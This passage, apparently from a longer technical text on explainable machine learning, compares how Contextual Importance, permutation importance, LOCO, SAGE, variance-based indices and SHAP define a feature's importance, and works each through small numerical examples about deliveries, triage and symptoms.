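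Another advantage of CI is its fixed scale. Varying one feature is a special case of varying all of them, so in theory it can't produce a wider range of outputs, and CI can't exceed 1. A CI of 0 means the feature can't affect this prediction, and a CI of 1 means it can move the prediction across the whole scale. Främling's early work gave CI values verbal labels, with "very important" for 0.9 and above. Influence scores from other popular methods have no fixed maximum, so a reader can compare features but can't easily tell whether a score is large.

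However, CU is undefined when a feature can't change the output, because max_j then equals min_j and the formula divides zero by zero. A program may still report a CU of 0 in this case, but that 0 doesn't mean the feature's value is bad.

CI also uses one definition for local and global importance. *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (2020) covered only single predictions and left global explanations to future work. Främling later averaged the local scores, as Harel and colleagues proposed for global scores in general. Because CI is never negative, the scores can't cancel each other out. In a linear model, the average equals every local score. Främling argues that averaging the absolute values of influence scores doesn't measure importance, because each score depends on how far the instance is from the baseline.

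### The choice of range

Like a utility weight, CI depends on the chosen range, even if the feature rarely takes its extreme values. A single record can therefore change every score. Suppose a clerk types 100 instead of 10 for one patient's A, and the analyst takes the ranges from the data. A now appears to cover 100 of 106 points, so for every patient its CI rises from 0.625 to 0.94 and the CI of B falls from 0.375 to 0.06. The error changes only that one patient's prediction and leaves the model unchanged.

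The usual way to protect against outliers is to trim the range, for example to the middle 95% of values. That would remove the typing error, but also the rare emergency, giving A a CI of zero. Frequency alone is not enough to distinguish a mistake from a rare event that matters.

Främling's software lets the user set the ranges, which is better when someone knows what the limits should be. A range taken from the training data is like the range of Monat's shortlist of cars, and a range that an expert sets in advance is like Monat's global scale. An applicant might want a third kind, the range of incomes they could realistically reach in the next year. Each range gives a legitimate CI for a different question, so a CI score means little unless the range is reported with it.

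### Inputs unlike the data

Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed can produce an input that couldn't exist. For example, to find the CI of age for a 58-year-old applicant who has worked for 35 years, the software runs the model on an 18-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The training data contain nobody like that, so the model had no examples from which to learn a sensible output. The software always tries both ends of the feature's range, where impossible combinations are most likely.

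Främling admitted this in 2020, and the papers of 2023 and 2024 divide the problem into three cases:

- **Predictable behavior.** The model's outputs stay between min_j and max_j even for strange inputs. Främling then sees no problem. Random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, are one example, and the neural network in the early work on CIU also had this property.
- **Unpredictable behavior.** Strange inputs can push the output too high or too low. Främling accepts that the sampling method is then unsuitable and suggests using only samples close enough to the training data.
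- **Detecting instability.** A CI or CU outside the range from 0 to 1 exposes a model that overshoots, so the user can remove the offending samples or correct the model.

The argument about predictable behavior is incomplete. Suppose the predicted probability of default for our applicant lies between 0.1 and 0.3 at every realistic age, but a random forest returns 0.9 for the impossible 18-year-old. The software can't detect any overshoot, because 0.9 is a valid probability, but the CI of age is now 0.8 instead of 0.2. Främling correctly points out that other methods based on altered inputs have similar trouble, but CI is especially vulnerable because it uses the most extreme output. One bad value among a hundred would change an average by less than 0.01.

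The value 0.8 is misleading for the applicant, but it is informative for an engineer who wants to know what the model does with age, since the model does return 0.9 for that input. In 2020 Främling suggested using unrealistic inputs on purpose to find inconsistencies in a model.

Keeping only samples near the training data would help the applicant, but someone has to decide how near they must be. For a person with 35 years of work experience, the filter might allow only ages above 50. The importance of age would then depend on how age correlates with work experience in the data, as well as on the model. Främling left this for future research in both papers.

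The test for instability can miss predictions far outside the range of the data. The samples include the instance itself, so f(x) always lies between the estimated min_j and max_j, and CU always stays between 0 and 1. CI can exceed 1, but only if varying the feature moves the prediction across a range wider than the full range of outputs in the data. In the Boston housing data, a standard test set, prices run from $5,000 to $50,000. If varying one feature took a prediction from $40,000 to $70,000, CI would be 30/45 = 0.67. The test would not flag this result, although the higher prediction is $20,000 above any price in the data.

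### Evaluations

Most of the evidence on CIU comes from Främling and co-authors. They compared it with Shapley values and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input. They tested whether each explanation fitted the output and matched the model's observed behavior. On the iris and Boston housing data, contextual influence and Shapley values gave similar results and passed both tests, while LIME did worse.

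However, the test of behavior favors CIU. Främling and colleagues judged CIU against graphs of the output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed, which they call the "CIU ground truth". CI and CU are measurements taken from the same graphs, so CIU could hardly fail the test. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* reports three user studies of explanations for medical images, but Främling was also one of its authors.

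In an independent comparison, *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) studied a random forest that predicts whether a neighborhood of Belém, Brazil, will have a homicide in the following month. The model uses the month and the counts of 34 types of crime, and it is right about three times in four. The researchers ranked the 35 features with CI and five other methods, and asked six public security experts to choose and rank the ten most relevant.

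No two methods' rankings had a correlation above 0.4. Only CI's ranking had a statistically significant positive correlation with any expert's, and this held for two of the six experts (p = 0.04 and 0.05). Ribeiro Filho and colleagues concluded that CI was the most suitable method for this model.

That is weak support, because six methods and six experts make 36 comparisons, of which about two would reach this level of significance by chance. The two experts also agreed closely with each other, so matching both is closer to matching one independent opinion than two. The scores are somewhat doubtful as well, because Ribeiro Filho and colleagues list CIU as a method without local explanations and report that CI and CU ranked the features identically. The definitions give no reason to expect identical rankings, since CU depends on a feature's current value and CI on how far the feature can move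 the output.

Even a close match would have been hard to interpret. The experts chose the crimes they believed had most to do with homicide in Belém, whereas CI measures how far each count can move the forest's prediction. The forest is wrong a quarter of the time, so it may rely on different crimes from the ones that matter in the city.

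## Importance as contribution to predictive accuracy

A feature's Contextual Importance is the same whether the model's output is right or wrong. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) instead equates a feature's importance with the predictive power it provides to the model, so a feature matters only if predictions get worse without it.

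Calculating a feature's contribution to predictive accuracy requires the true outcomes and a loss function, while a utility weight requires neither. The calculation also requires a way to remove the feature, since most models can't run with an input missing. The main methods are to shuffle the feature's values, train a new model without the feature, or average the model's output over the feature's possible values.

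### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests. Each tree in a forest trains on a random part of the data, and Breiman shuffled a feature among the rows that the tree had not seen. The same idea works for any model:

1. Compute the model's average loss on a dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j across the rows, leaving the other features and the outcomes in place.
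3. Run the same model on the altered rows and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one.
5. Repeat with other shuffles and average the results.

If x̃_j stands for the shuffled values and x_−j for all the other features, the score is

PI_j = E[L(y, f(x̃_j, x_−j))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

where E denotes an average and L the loss.

Suppose a courier firm estimates the minutes a delivery takes with the formula f = 2 × kilometers + parcels. The table shows five deliveries, with squared errors in brackets. We shuffle a column by moving each value down one row and the last value to the top.

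| Delivery | Kilometers | Parcels | Actual minutes | Prediction | Prediction, kilometers shuffled | Prediction, parcels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 (1) | 13 (49) | 6 (0) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 (1) | 3 (1) | 7 (9) |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 8 (0) | 6 (4) | 7 (1) |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 13 (1) | 11 (9) | 10 (16) |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 14 (1) | 12 (1) | 15 (4) |
| Mean squared error | | | | 0.8 | 12.8 | 6.0 |

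The permutation importance of distance is 12.8 − 0.8 = 12.0, and that of parcels is 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.2.

A different shuffle would give different scores. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) avoids this by giving each row the feature value of every other row in turn, which makes 20 combinations here. The scores are then 18.0 for distance and 6.5 for parcels, so those from our single shuffle were quite inaccurate. A large dataset has too many combinations to try, so software averages over a few shuffles.

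Importance should normally be measured on rows the model did not train on. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that pure noise can look important on the training data because an overfitted model has learned to use it. Fisher and colleagues prove that training and scoring on the same rows is safe if there are enough rows and the class of models is simple enough, but few people who train a large model can check that condition.

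### Which loss, and a difference or a ratio

Fisher and colleagues define their version of the score, model reliance, as the ratio of the error after shuffling to the error before it. In the courier example, it is 12.8/0.8 = 16 for distance and 7.5 for parcels. A ratio of 1 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged.

For one model on one dataset, the ratio equals 1 plus the difference divided by the original error, so both measures rank the features identically. The two can disagree across models. If another formula has an error of 4 that rises to 16 when distance is shuffled, the difference is again 12, but the ratio is only 4. The ratio has no units, so converting the times from minutes to seconds leaves it unchanged but multiplies a difference in squared errors by 3,600. However, the ratio grows without limit as a model's original error approaches zero, and it is undefined when that error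 is zero.

The choice of loss matters more. With absolute instead of squared errors, the same shuffles give distance a score of 2.0 and parcels 1.2, so distance is 1.7 times as important as parcels rather than 2.3 times. Squaring gives great weight to the one very bad prediction, for delivery 1.

The choice of loss can reverse the ranking of features. If every patient's true severity equals the triage score f = A + B, the permutation importance is 1.98 for A and 6 for B under squared error, and about 0.2 and 2 under absolute error. The ranking changes if the hospital only needs to flag patients whose severity is above 8 and the loss is the share of patients misclassified. Shuffling A then misclassifies about 2% of patients. B has zero importance because only A can lift a score above 6, so shuffling B never changes which patients are flagged.

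Importance based on squared error can also miss informative features. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which one feature determines the average outcome and another determines only how widely outcomes scatter around it. The best model under squared error predicts the average, which doesn't depend on the second feature, so that feature's importance is zero. Under cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes a model for giving low probability to the actual outcome, using the second feature would reduce the loss.

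### Refitting without the feature

Permutation importance describes one fixed model. If the courier firm wants to know whether it can stop recording distances, it should ask how well a new formula would do without them. Jing Lei and colleagues proposed a score for this purpose in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). It is called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out":

1. Train a model on all the features.
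2. Delete feature j and train another model with the same algorithm.
3. Compute both models' losses on new data and subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's.

For the five deliveries, let the algorithm be least squares, which finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error. We have no new data, so we measure the error on the same rows used to fit the formula. The error is 0.17 with both features, 2.70 without distance and 3.68 without parcels. LOCO is therefore 2.5 for distance and 3.5 for parcels, which reverses the permutation ranking.

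Distance matters more to the firm's formula, but accuracy falls more when the parcel count is removed and the model is refitted. Both results are correct. The firm's formula gives a kilometer twice the weight of a parcel, while the least-squares formula gives a kilometer a coefficient of 1.4 and a parcel 1.7. Longer trips also tend to carry more parcels, so each feature can partly replace the other after refitting.

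Fisher and colleagues call the refitted quantity "algorithm reliance". It depends on two models, so it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. For example, Harel and colleagues train lasso and ridge, two kinds of penalized linear regression, on data with two identical columns. The models make the same predictions, but lasso puts all the weight on one column and ridge divides it equally. Permutation importance therefore differs between the models, but LOCO is zero for both columns in both models because either column can replace the other.

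Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for these scores, ask analysts to choose among three targets:

- **Model importance** concerns one trained model, such as the one a bank has in use.
- **Learner importance** concerns an algorithm, averaged over the models it produces from different samples of training data.
- **Importance in the data-generating process** concerns the best possible predictor, which analysts approximate by searching over many kinds of model.

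LOCO can serve the last of these. *Regional Explanations* describes a general version by Williamson and colleagues, which compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores feature j. The score is how much worse the second model performs on a measure the analyst chooses, such as R² (the share of variance explained) or accuracy (the proportion of correct classifications).

Burk and colleagues ran both methods on simulated data with the equation y = 2x_1 + x_3 + noise. The data also included two features that aren't in the equation, x_2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x_1, and x_4, which is unrelated to all the other variables. For a random forest, x_1 was 3.7 times as important as x_3 under permutation but only 1.5 times as important under LOCO, because the forest refitted without x_1 could recover much of its information from x_2.

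Many different models may predict almost equally well, and statisticians call such a group a Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues measure importance across this set, a middle option between using one model and using the best possible model. They compute the lowest and highest model reliance within the set. If even the highest value is low, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is high, no model of that type can predict well without the feature.

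They used this range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, without access to the model. Among models that reproduced the scores fairly accurately, none relied mainly on race, sex or likely proxies for them. This conclusion applies to COMPAS only if at least one of those models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't verify.

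### SAGE: sharing out the accuracy

LOCO removes one feature at a time from the full set. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) warns that LOCO can miss the value of a group of features because it covers only p of the 2^p possible subsets of p features. The two identical columns are the extreme case, because each scores zero even though deleting both could make the model far less accurate.

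SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, considers every subset. Covert and colleagues first define the predictive power of a set S of features as

v(S) = E[L(y, f_∅)] − E[L(y, f_S(x_S))]

Here f_∅ is the average prediction, and f_S is the model's output averaged over the possible values of the features outside S. So v(S) is how much the loss falls when the model uses the features in S instead of none. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game, which is the average increase in v when the feature is added, over all possible orders of adding the features. The SAGE values sum to v of the full set, which is the model's entire improvement over the average prediction.

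With many features there are far too many orders to try, so the algorithm samples them:

1. Pick a random row of data and a random order of the features. Start from the average prediction and compute its loss for that row.
2. Reveal the row's true value of the first feature in the order. Fill in the others with values from other rows, run the model several times and average the outputs.
3. Credit the feature with the fall in loss, or debit it if the loss rises.
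4. Reveal the remaining features one by one in the same way.
5. Repeat for many rows and orders, and average each feature's credits.

Delivery 4 covered 4 kilometers with 5 parcels and took 14 minutes. The average prediction for the five deliveries is 9, so the starting loss is (14 − 9)² = 25. Revealing the distance raises the prediction to 11 and cuts the loss to 9, a credit of 16. Revealing the parcels then raises the prediction to 13 and cuts the loss to 1, a credit of 8. In the opposite order, distance gets 8 and parcels get 16, so each feature's average credit is 12. Averaging these credits over the five deliveries gives SAGE values of 8.8 for distance and 5.6 for parcels. They sum to 14.4, which is the drop in mean loss from 15.2 with the average prediction to 0.8 with the formula.

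This calculation uses marginal removal, which fills in missing values without regard to the revealed ones. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal, which draws the missing values given the revealed ones, but use marginal removal in practice because it is much easier. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that conditional removal can give a feature credit merely for being correlated with one that the model uses.

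Covert and colleagues tested whether SAGE values represent predictive power by retraining models on thousands of random subsets of features. They then correlated each subset's summed scores with the retrained model's performance. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE, 0.992 for permutation importance and 0.978 for LOCO. On images of handwritten digits, where the features are 784 pixels, SAGE and permutation importance both reached 0.49, while LOCO fell to −0.45 because removing almost any single pixel barely affects performance.

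These results are a strong argument against using LOCO on hundreds of overlapping features, but a weak one for preferring SAGE to permutation importance. SAGE and permutation importance differed by at most 0.003 on each of the five datasets, and permutation importance was slightly ahead on one.

SAGE can also help find faults in a model already in use. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month in the bank data by one, the model's accuracy fell, and a drop in the month's SAGE value pointed to the corrupted column. CI alone could not have detected the error, because the range of outputs the model can produce doesn't depend on whether the month is correct.

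### Variance-based scores

If the outcomes aren't available, an analyst can use the model's own output instead and measure how well one could predict f(x) without the feature. Under squared error, the resulting importance scores are shares of the variance of f(x). Engineers have long used such shares to study how sensitive a simulation is to its inputs.

When features are independent, there are two standard shares, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

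First-order index = Var(E[f(x) | x_j]) / Var(f(x))

Total index = E[Var(f(x) | x_−j)] / Var(f(x))

The first-order index is the share of variance that feature j explains alone. The total index is the share left unexplained after all other features are known, so it includes every interaction that involves j. Shapley effects are the Shapley values of Var(E[f(x) | x_S]), which divide each interaction among the features involved. The triage score has no interactions, so all three methods attribute about 25% of the variance to A and 75% to B. CI gave A 0.625 and B 0.375 because it measures how far a feature can move the output, whereas variance depends on how much the feature usually moves it.

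Covert and colleagues show that Shapley effects are the SAGE values obtained under squared error when the model's prediction f(x) replaces the outcome y. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) similarly place local, variance-based and loss-based scores in one framework. The scores differ in the quantity assigned to each set of features: a single prediction for local scores, the variance of the predictions for variance-based scores, and the model's performance for loss-based scores.

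For real-valued outcomes, Shapley effects and SAGE values agree when the model's prediction is exactly the average outcome for each input. They can differ widely when the model is bad. Suppose a model outputs the value of x, and the outcome is independent of x, with both having mean 0 and variance 1. Variance-based scores give x 100% of the importance. Its permutation importance is 0, because shuffling x leaves the mean squared error at 2. Its SAGE value is −1, because always predicting 0 would reduce the error to 1. All three numbers are correct, but an applicant could learn only from the variance-based score that x determined the model's result.

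### Scores for a single case

Importance scores based on accuracy have local versions, since a loss is an average over cases. The simplest is the change in loss on one case when a feature is shuffled. In the courier table, shuffling distance raised the squared error by 48 for delivery 1 and not at all for deliveries 2 and 5. Shuffling parcels lowered the error for delivery 1 from 1 to 0, because a wrong parcel count happened to improve the prediction, so parcels has a local score of −1 for that delivery. A feature's permutation importance is the average of its local scores over the five deliveries.

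LOCO works the same way, comparing the full and refitted models on a single case. An estimate from one case is noisy, so *Regional Explanations* groups cases whose changes in loss are similar across all features and reports the average change for each group.

One can also compute Shapley values for the loss on a single case, as we did for delivery 4. Averaging a feature's values over all cases gives its SAGE value. These single-case scores are local and measure predictiveness, so they are an exception to the claim in *Rule of Thumb* that every earlier local method relied on sensitivity.

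These scores are more useful to an auditor than to a loan applicant. An auditor who knows that a borrower defaulted can find out which features pushed the prediction toward or away from that outcome. When the bank decides whether to lend, nobody knows the outcome yet, so the scores can't be computed, and if the bank refuses the loan, they never can be. The scores also depend on luck. If delivery 4 had taken 9 minutes because traffic was light, both features would have had negative scores, even with the same inputs and the same prediction.

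### The case for accuracy scores

The strongest reason to define importance by accuracy is that it connects a score to facts about the world. Ewald and colleagues prove that if the full and reduced models are the best possible under squared error or cross-entropy, a nonzero LOCO means that the feature carries information about the outcome that the other features don't. Under cross-entropy, a LOCO of zero also means that the feature carries no such information. A doctor could use this to decide whether a blood test is worth doing given the results she already has.

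When the model is the best possible one and the loss is cross-entropy, a feature's SAGE value is a weighted average of the information the feature adds to different sets of other features, where information means the reduction in uncertainty about the target.

Analysts can't be certain that they have the best possible model, and Ewald and colleagues worry that searching for one leads to needlessly complex models. A feature that carries information about an outcome also doesn't necessarily cause it. For example, a symptom may be an excellent predictor of a disease even though treating the symptom won't cure the disease.

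Importance scores can guide feature selection, but a ranking alone isn't enough. Covert and colleagues retrained digit classifiers on the highest-ranked pixels and found that SAGE had picked the most useful ones. But SAGE gives two identical columns the same score, so a researcher who keeps the top two features may keep the same information twice. LOCO gives both columns a score of zero, so deleting every feature that scores zero would lose that information altogether. The safe procedure is to remove features one at a time and recompute the scores after each removal, or to score features in groups.

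Analysts can also compute confidence intervals for accuracy-based scores, because the losses on separate cases can be treated as a sample. For LOCO, Lei and colleagues train on one part of the data and apply a standard test to the differences in loss on the rest. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) recommends the median difference over the mean for analysts who want weaker assumptions. To account for variation in training as well, analysts can refit the model on many random subsamples. These overlap, so a naive interval is far too narrow, and Burk and colleagues provide a correction. They cite advice to use 10 to 15 subsamples and a later recommendation of 25, each with 90% of the data for training. Anyone who tests many features should also adjust for the number of tests.

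A narrow interval can still mislead. In the simulation by Burk and colleagues, x_2 does not appear in the equation, but the corrected interval for its permutation importance ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017 in units of R² and excluded zero. Under LOCO, even the unrelated feature x_4 was significant, with a p-value below 10⁻³². The effect was tiny and probably came from a default setting. The random forest considers two features at each split when it has four to choose from, but only one when it has three, so deleting any column changed the algorithm as well as the information. The loss did change in both tests, but because of the model or the software, not because the features affected the outcome.

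### Reliance without accuracy

The main objection to this definition is that a model can rely heavily on a feature without predicting any better. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, x_2 is an exact copy of x_1, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model is f = x_1 − x_2. The model always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling x_1 breaks the match between the columns, so the predictions vary and the squared error rises from 1 to 3. The permutation importance of x_1 is therefore 2, although x_1 has no predictive value.

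Permutation importance can also rate irrelevant features as relevant in trained models. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to 7,000 simulated cases, in which x_2 was almost a copy of x_1 and neither had any connection with the outcome. The fitted model contained the terms 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2, which almost canceled out on the original data. Permuting either feature broke the cancellation, so permutation importance rated both as relevant. LOCO correctly rated neither as relevant.

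The problem can occur without correlated features. Suppose the outcome equals x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts 2x. Its squared error is 1, no better than always predicting the average. Shuffling x raises the error to 5, so the permutation importance is 4. In a perfect model, f = x, the permutation importance would be only 2, so exaggerating the effect of x doubles its importance even though it makes the predictions worse. The SAGE value of x in the exaggerating model is 0, because SAGE compares the model's error with the error from always using its average prediction, instead of with the error after shuffling x.

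For learning about the data or choosing features, it is fair to blame permutation importance for the problem and to treat LOCO and SAGE as proper measures of accuracy. But they don't help someone refused a loan by the exaggerating model. In that case x alone determined the decision, even though its SAGE value of 0 means that it gives the model no useful accuracy overall.

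## Importance as a share of one prediction's distance from a baseline

Suppose the exaggerating model, f = 2x, refuses an applicant with x = −1.5. The applicant's score is −3 and the average score is 0. The third definition of importance divides this gap of −3 among the features. Since x is the only feature, it gets the whole gap, whether or not the model predicts well.

With more than one feature, we need a rule for dividing the gap between the prediction and the baseline among them. The most widely used rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among members who contributed different amounts.

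### The Shapley value

A game has d players, and a value function v gives the amount v(S) that any group S of them would earn on its own. An empty group earns nothing. Let the players join one at a time and credit each with the increase in earnings when they join. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

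The sum covers every group S that leaves out player j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before j when the players are put in a random order.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The payments add up to what the whole group earns. Two players who would add the same amount to any group get the same payment. A player who never adds anything gets nothing. If two games are combined into one, each player's payment in the combined game is the sum of their payments in the two separate games.

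*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof. Any game is a sum of simple games in which one team earns a fixed amount if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. In each simple game, the first three properties require the team's members to share the amount equally and everyone else to get zero. By the fourth property, each player's share in the original game is the sum of that player's shares in the simple games.

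### SHAP values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier uses of this idea in machine learning together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The players are the features of one input x, and the value of a set S is the average prediction when we know only the features in S:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The baseline is the average prediction over the data, E[f(X)], which is the expected prediction when no features are known. A feature's SHAP value is its average effect on the expected prediction as we learn the features one by one.

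An example from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, has two features, so there are only two orders to check. A model gives a disease risk of 80 to patients who have both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. If all we know is that a patient has a fever, the expected risk is 40, because half of feverish patients also have a cough. The same is true if all we know about is the cough. For a patient with both symptoms, we have to divide 80 − 20 = 60:

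| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Cough, then fever | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 30 |

In terms of simple games, each symptom earns 20 alone and the pair earns another 20 together, which they split.

Suppose a second model adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough. The patient's risk is then 90, the average is 25, and the SHAP values are 30 for fever and 35 for cough. An older method for decision trees, by Ando Saabas, uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. The first model's tree splits on fever first, so cough gets 40. The second model's tree splits on cough first, so fever gets 40 and cough gets only 25, even though cough has a larger effect in the second model.

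Lundberg and Lee rule out such behavior with the last of three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** The baseline and the feature scores add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score doesn't fall.

They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. But the theorem applies only once someone has chosen the value function v. When features are correlated, marginal and conditional removal give different values of v(S), so they produce two different sets of SHAP values, each unique for its own v. According to Sarpong and Commey, this choice is often the most consequential one in the method.

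People seem to find the division natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first fever model to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split, but this was the obvious answer because the two symptoms were interchangeable. The 2017 paper tested a harder case, in which three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and the group won $5 because its best score was 5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money and found that the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with rival methods. This is evidence that people consider the division fair, but not that it helps them understand a model.

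Calculating the values exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d sets of features, which is over a million sets for 20 features. For models made of decision trees, a faster method called Tree SHAP can compute the values for one prediction in 0.08 seconds with 1,000 trees and 100 features. For other models, software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, also gives each feature a score for one prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. A penalty for complexity keeps most explanations short.

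Lundberg and Lee show that, with one particular set of weights and no penalty, LIME's linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values that SHAP uses. These weights are infinite for the copy that keeps every feature and for the one that keeps none, which forces the fit to match both the prediction and the baseline. LIME's own weights don't force this match. In the first fever example, the average predictions are 20 with no symptoms known, 40 with either one and 80 with both. A linear fit that weights these four averages equally still gives each symptom its Shapley value of 30, but it predicts 15 instead of 20 with no symptoms known and 75 instead of 80 with both.

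### Linear models

For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value has a simple formula. If we know the features in S, the best we can do for the others is to use their means:

v(S) = w0 + Σ_{i in S} w_i x_i + Σ_{i not in S} w_i E[X_i]

When we learn feature j, the term w_j E[X_j] becomes w_j x_j and nothing else changes. The credit is therefore the same in every order, and the average is

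φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[X_j])

The baseline is w0 + Σ w_i E[X_i], the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee give the intercept w0 as the baseline in this case, but with that baseline the scores generally wouldn't add up to the prediction. With marginal removal, the formula also holds for correlated features.

In the courier firm's formula, f = 2 × kilometers + parcels, both features have a mean of 3, so the average prediction is 9 minutes.

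| Delivery | Kilometers | Parcels | Prediction | φ, kilometers | φ, parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | +2 | +2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | +4 | +1 |

Distance has twice the coefficient of parcels, but its SHAP value for delivery 3 is zero because the trip was of average length. It would be zero whatever the coefficient. A coefficient, a utility weight and a CI score are the same for all five deliveries, while a SHAP value depends on how far the feature's value for that delivery is from average.

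Främling tested a linear model with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on an input where every feature had its average value. The correct SHAP values are all zero. Estimates from sampling software averaged between −0.001 and 0.004 over 50 runs, and their signs changed at random between runs. Someone who saw a bar chart from a single run might think that one feature had raised the prediction and another had lowered it. The formula above avoids these random signs, which are a fault of the software, but it still gives every feature a value of zero.

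### Why this case differs from others

The zero for delivery 3 is correct, since an average distance can't explain a difference from the average. The best argument for the third definition is that people who ask for an explanation often want to know why they were treated differently from others. Utility weights can't explain that difference, but SHAP values account for all of it. Delivery 5's prediction is 5 minutes above average, with 4 minutes from distance and 1 from parcels. The scores are in minutes, so each can be interpreted without the others. CI scores of 2/3 and 1/3 for the same delivery show what could change the prediction, but not why it is 14 minutes rather than 9.

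Local scores can also identify features that a global ranking misses. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to rate the sentiment of tweets about airlines. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the feature that a method ranked as most responsible for lowering the rating, replaced its value with one from a random tweet, and measured how much the rating rose. SHAP produced the largest total rise. Global methods had to use the same feature for every tweet. Permutation importance, for instance, selected the word "thank", so it could attribute a low rating only to the absence of that word.

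A reader can also choose the comparison group. Suppose the courier firm compares delivery 5 only with the two longest trips, deliveries 4 and 5. The average prediction is then 13.5, and the scores are +1 for distance and −0.5 for parcels. The parcel count, which raised the prediction relative to all deliveries, lowers it relative to the long trips. In *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) make this kind of comparison for health insurance, dividing the difference between one customer's premium and an average policyholder's among the features.

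In that study the baseline is a single point. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) lists using such a baseline as one of three common ways to remove a feature, alongside marginal and conditional removal. The prediction for an average person equals the average prediction if the model is linear, but often doesn't otherwise. In the fever data, the average patient would have half a fever and half a cough, and the model's prediction for such a patient would not be meaningful.

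If features interact, changing the baseline can shift all of one feature's credit to another, even though the model and the prediction stay the same. Take f = x_1 x_2 at the point (1, 1), an example from Sarpong and Commey. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), x_1 gets 0 and x_2 gets 1, because x_1 has the same value at both points and so contributes nothing to the difference in output. A SHAP value therefore needs to be reported with its baseline, just as a CI score needs to be reported with its range.

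### From local scores to a global one

Each feature's SHAP values in the courier table add up to zero, so a plain average is useless as a global score. This happens in any linear model if the baseline comes from the same data. Lundberg and colleagues drop the signs first and take the mean of |φ_j| over the dataset. For the courier formula, this gives 2.4 minutes for distance and 1.2 for parcels. In general, a linear model gives

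mean |φ_j| = |w_j| × mean |x_j − E[X_j]|

The second factor is the feature's mean absolute deviation, a measure of spread.

Lundberg and colleagues compared the mean absolute SHAP value with three other scores on the second fever model, in which cough has the larger effect. The mean absolute SHAP value is 25 for cough and 20 for fever, and permutation importance also ranks cough first. The other two scores, which many tree packages report, wrongly rank fever first. One is the number of times the tree splits on a feature, which is two for fever and one for cough. The other, called gain, is the total reduction in squared error from a feature's splits, which is 800 for fever and 625 for cough. Gain is higher for fever only because the tree splits on it second, and the whole effect of the interaction between the symptoms is counted toward the later split. If the tree split on fever first, the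 gains would be 400 for fever and 1,025 for cough.

The mean absolute SHAP value is now a routine global score. The SHAP software ranks features by it by default, and medical researchers also use it. For example, *Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging Brain Age Investigation in Athletes* averages absolute SHAP values to find which brain measurements most influence a model that estimates a person's age from a scan.

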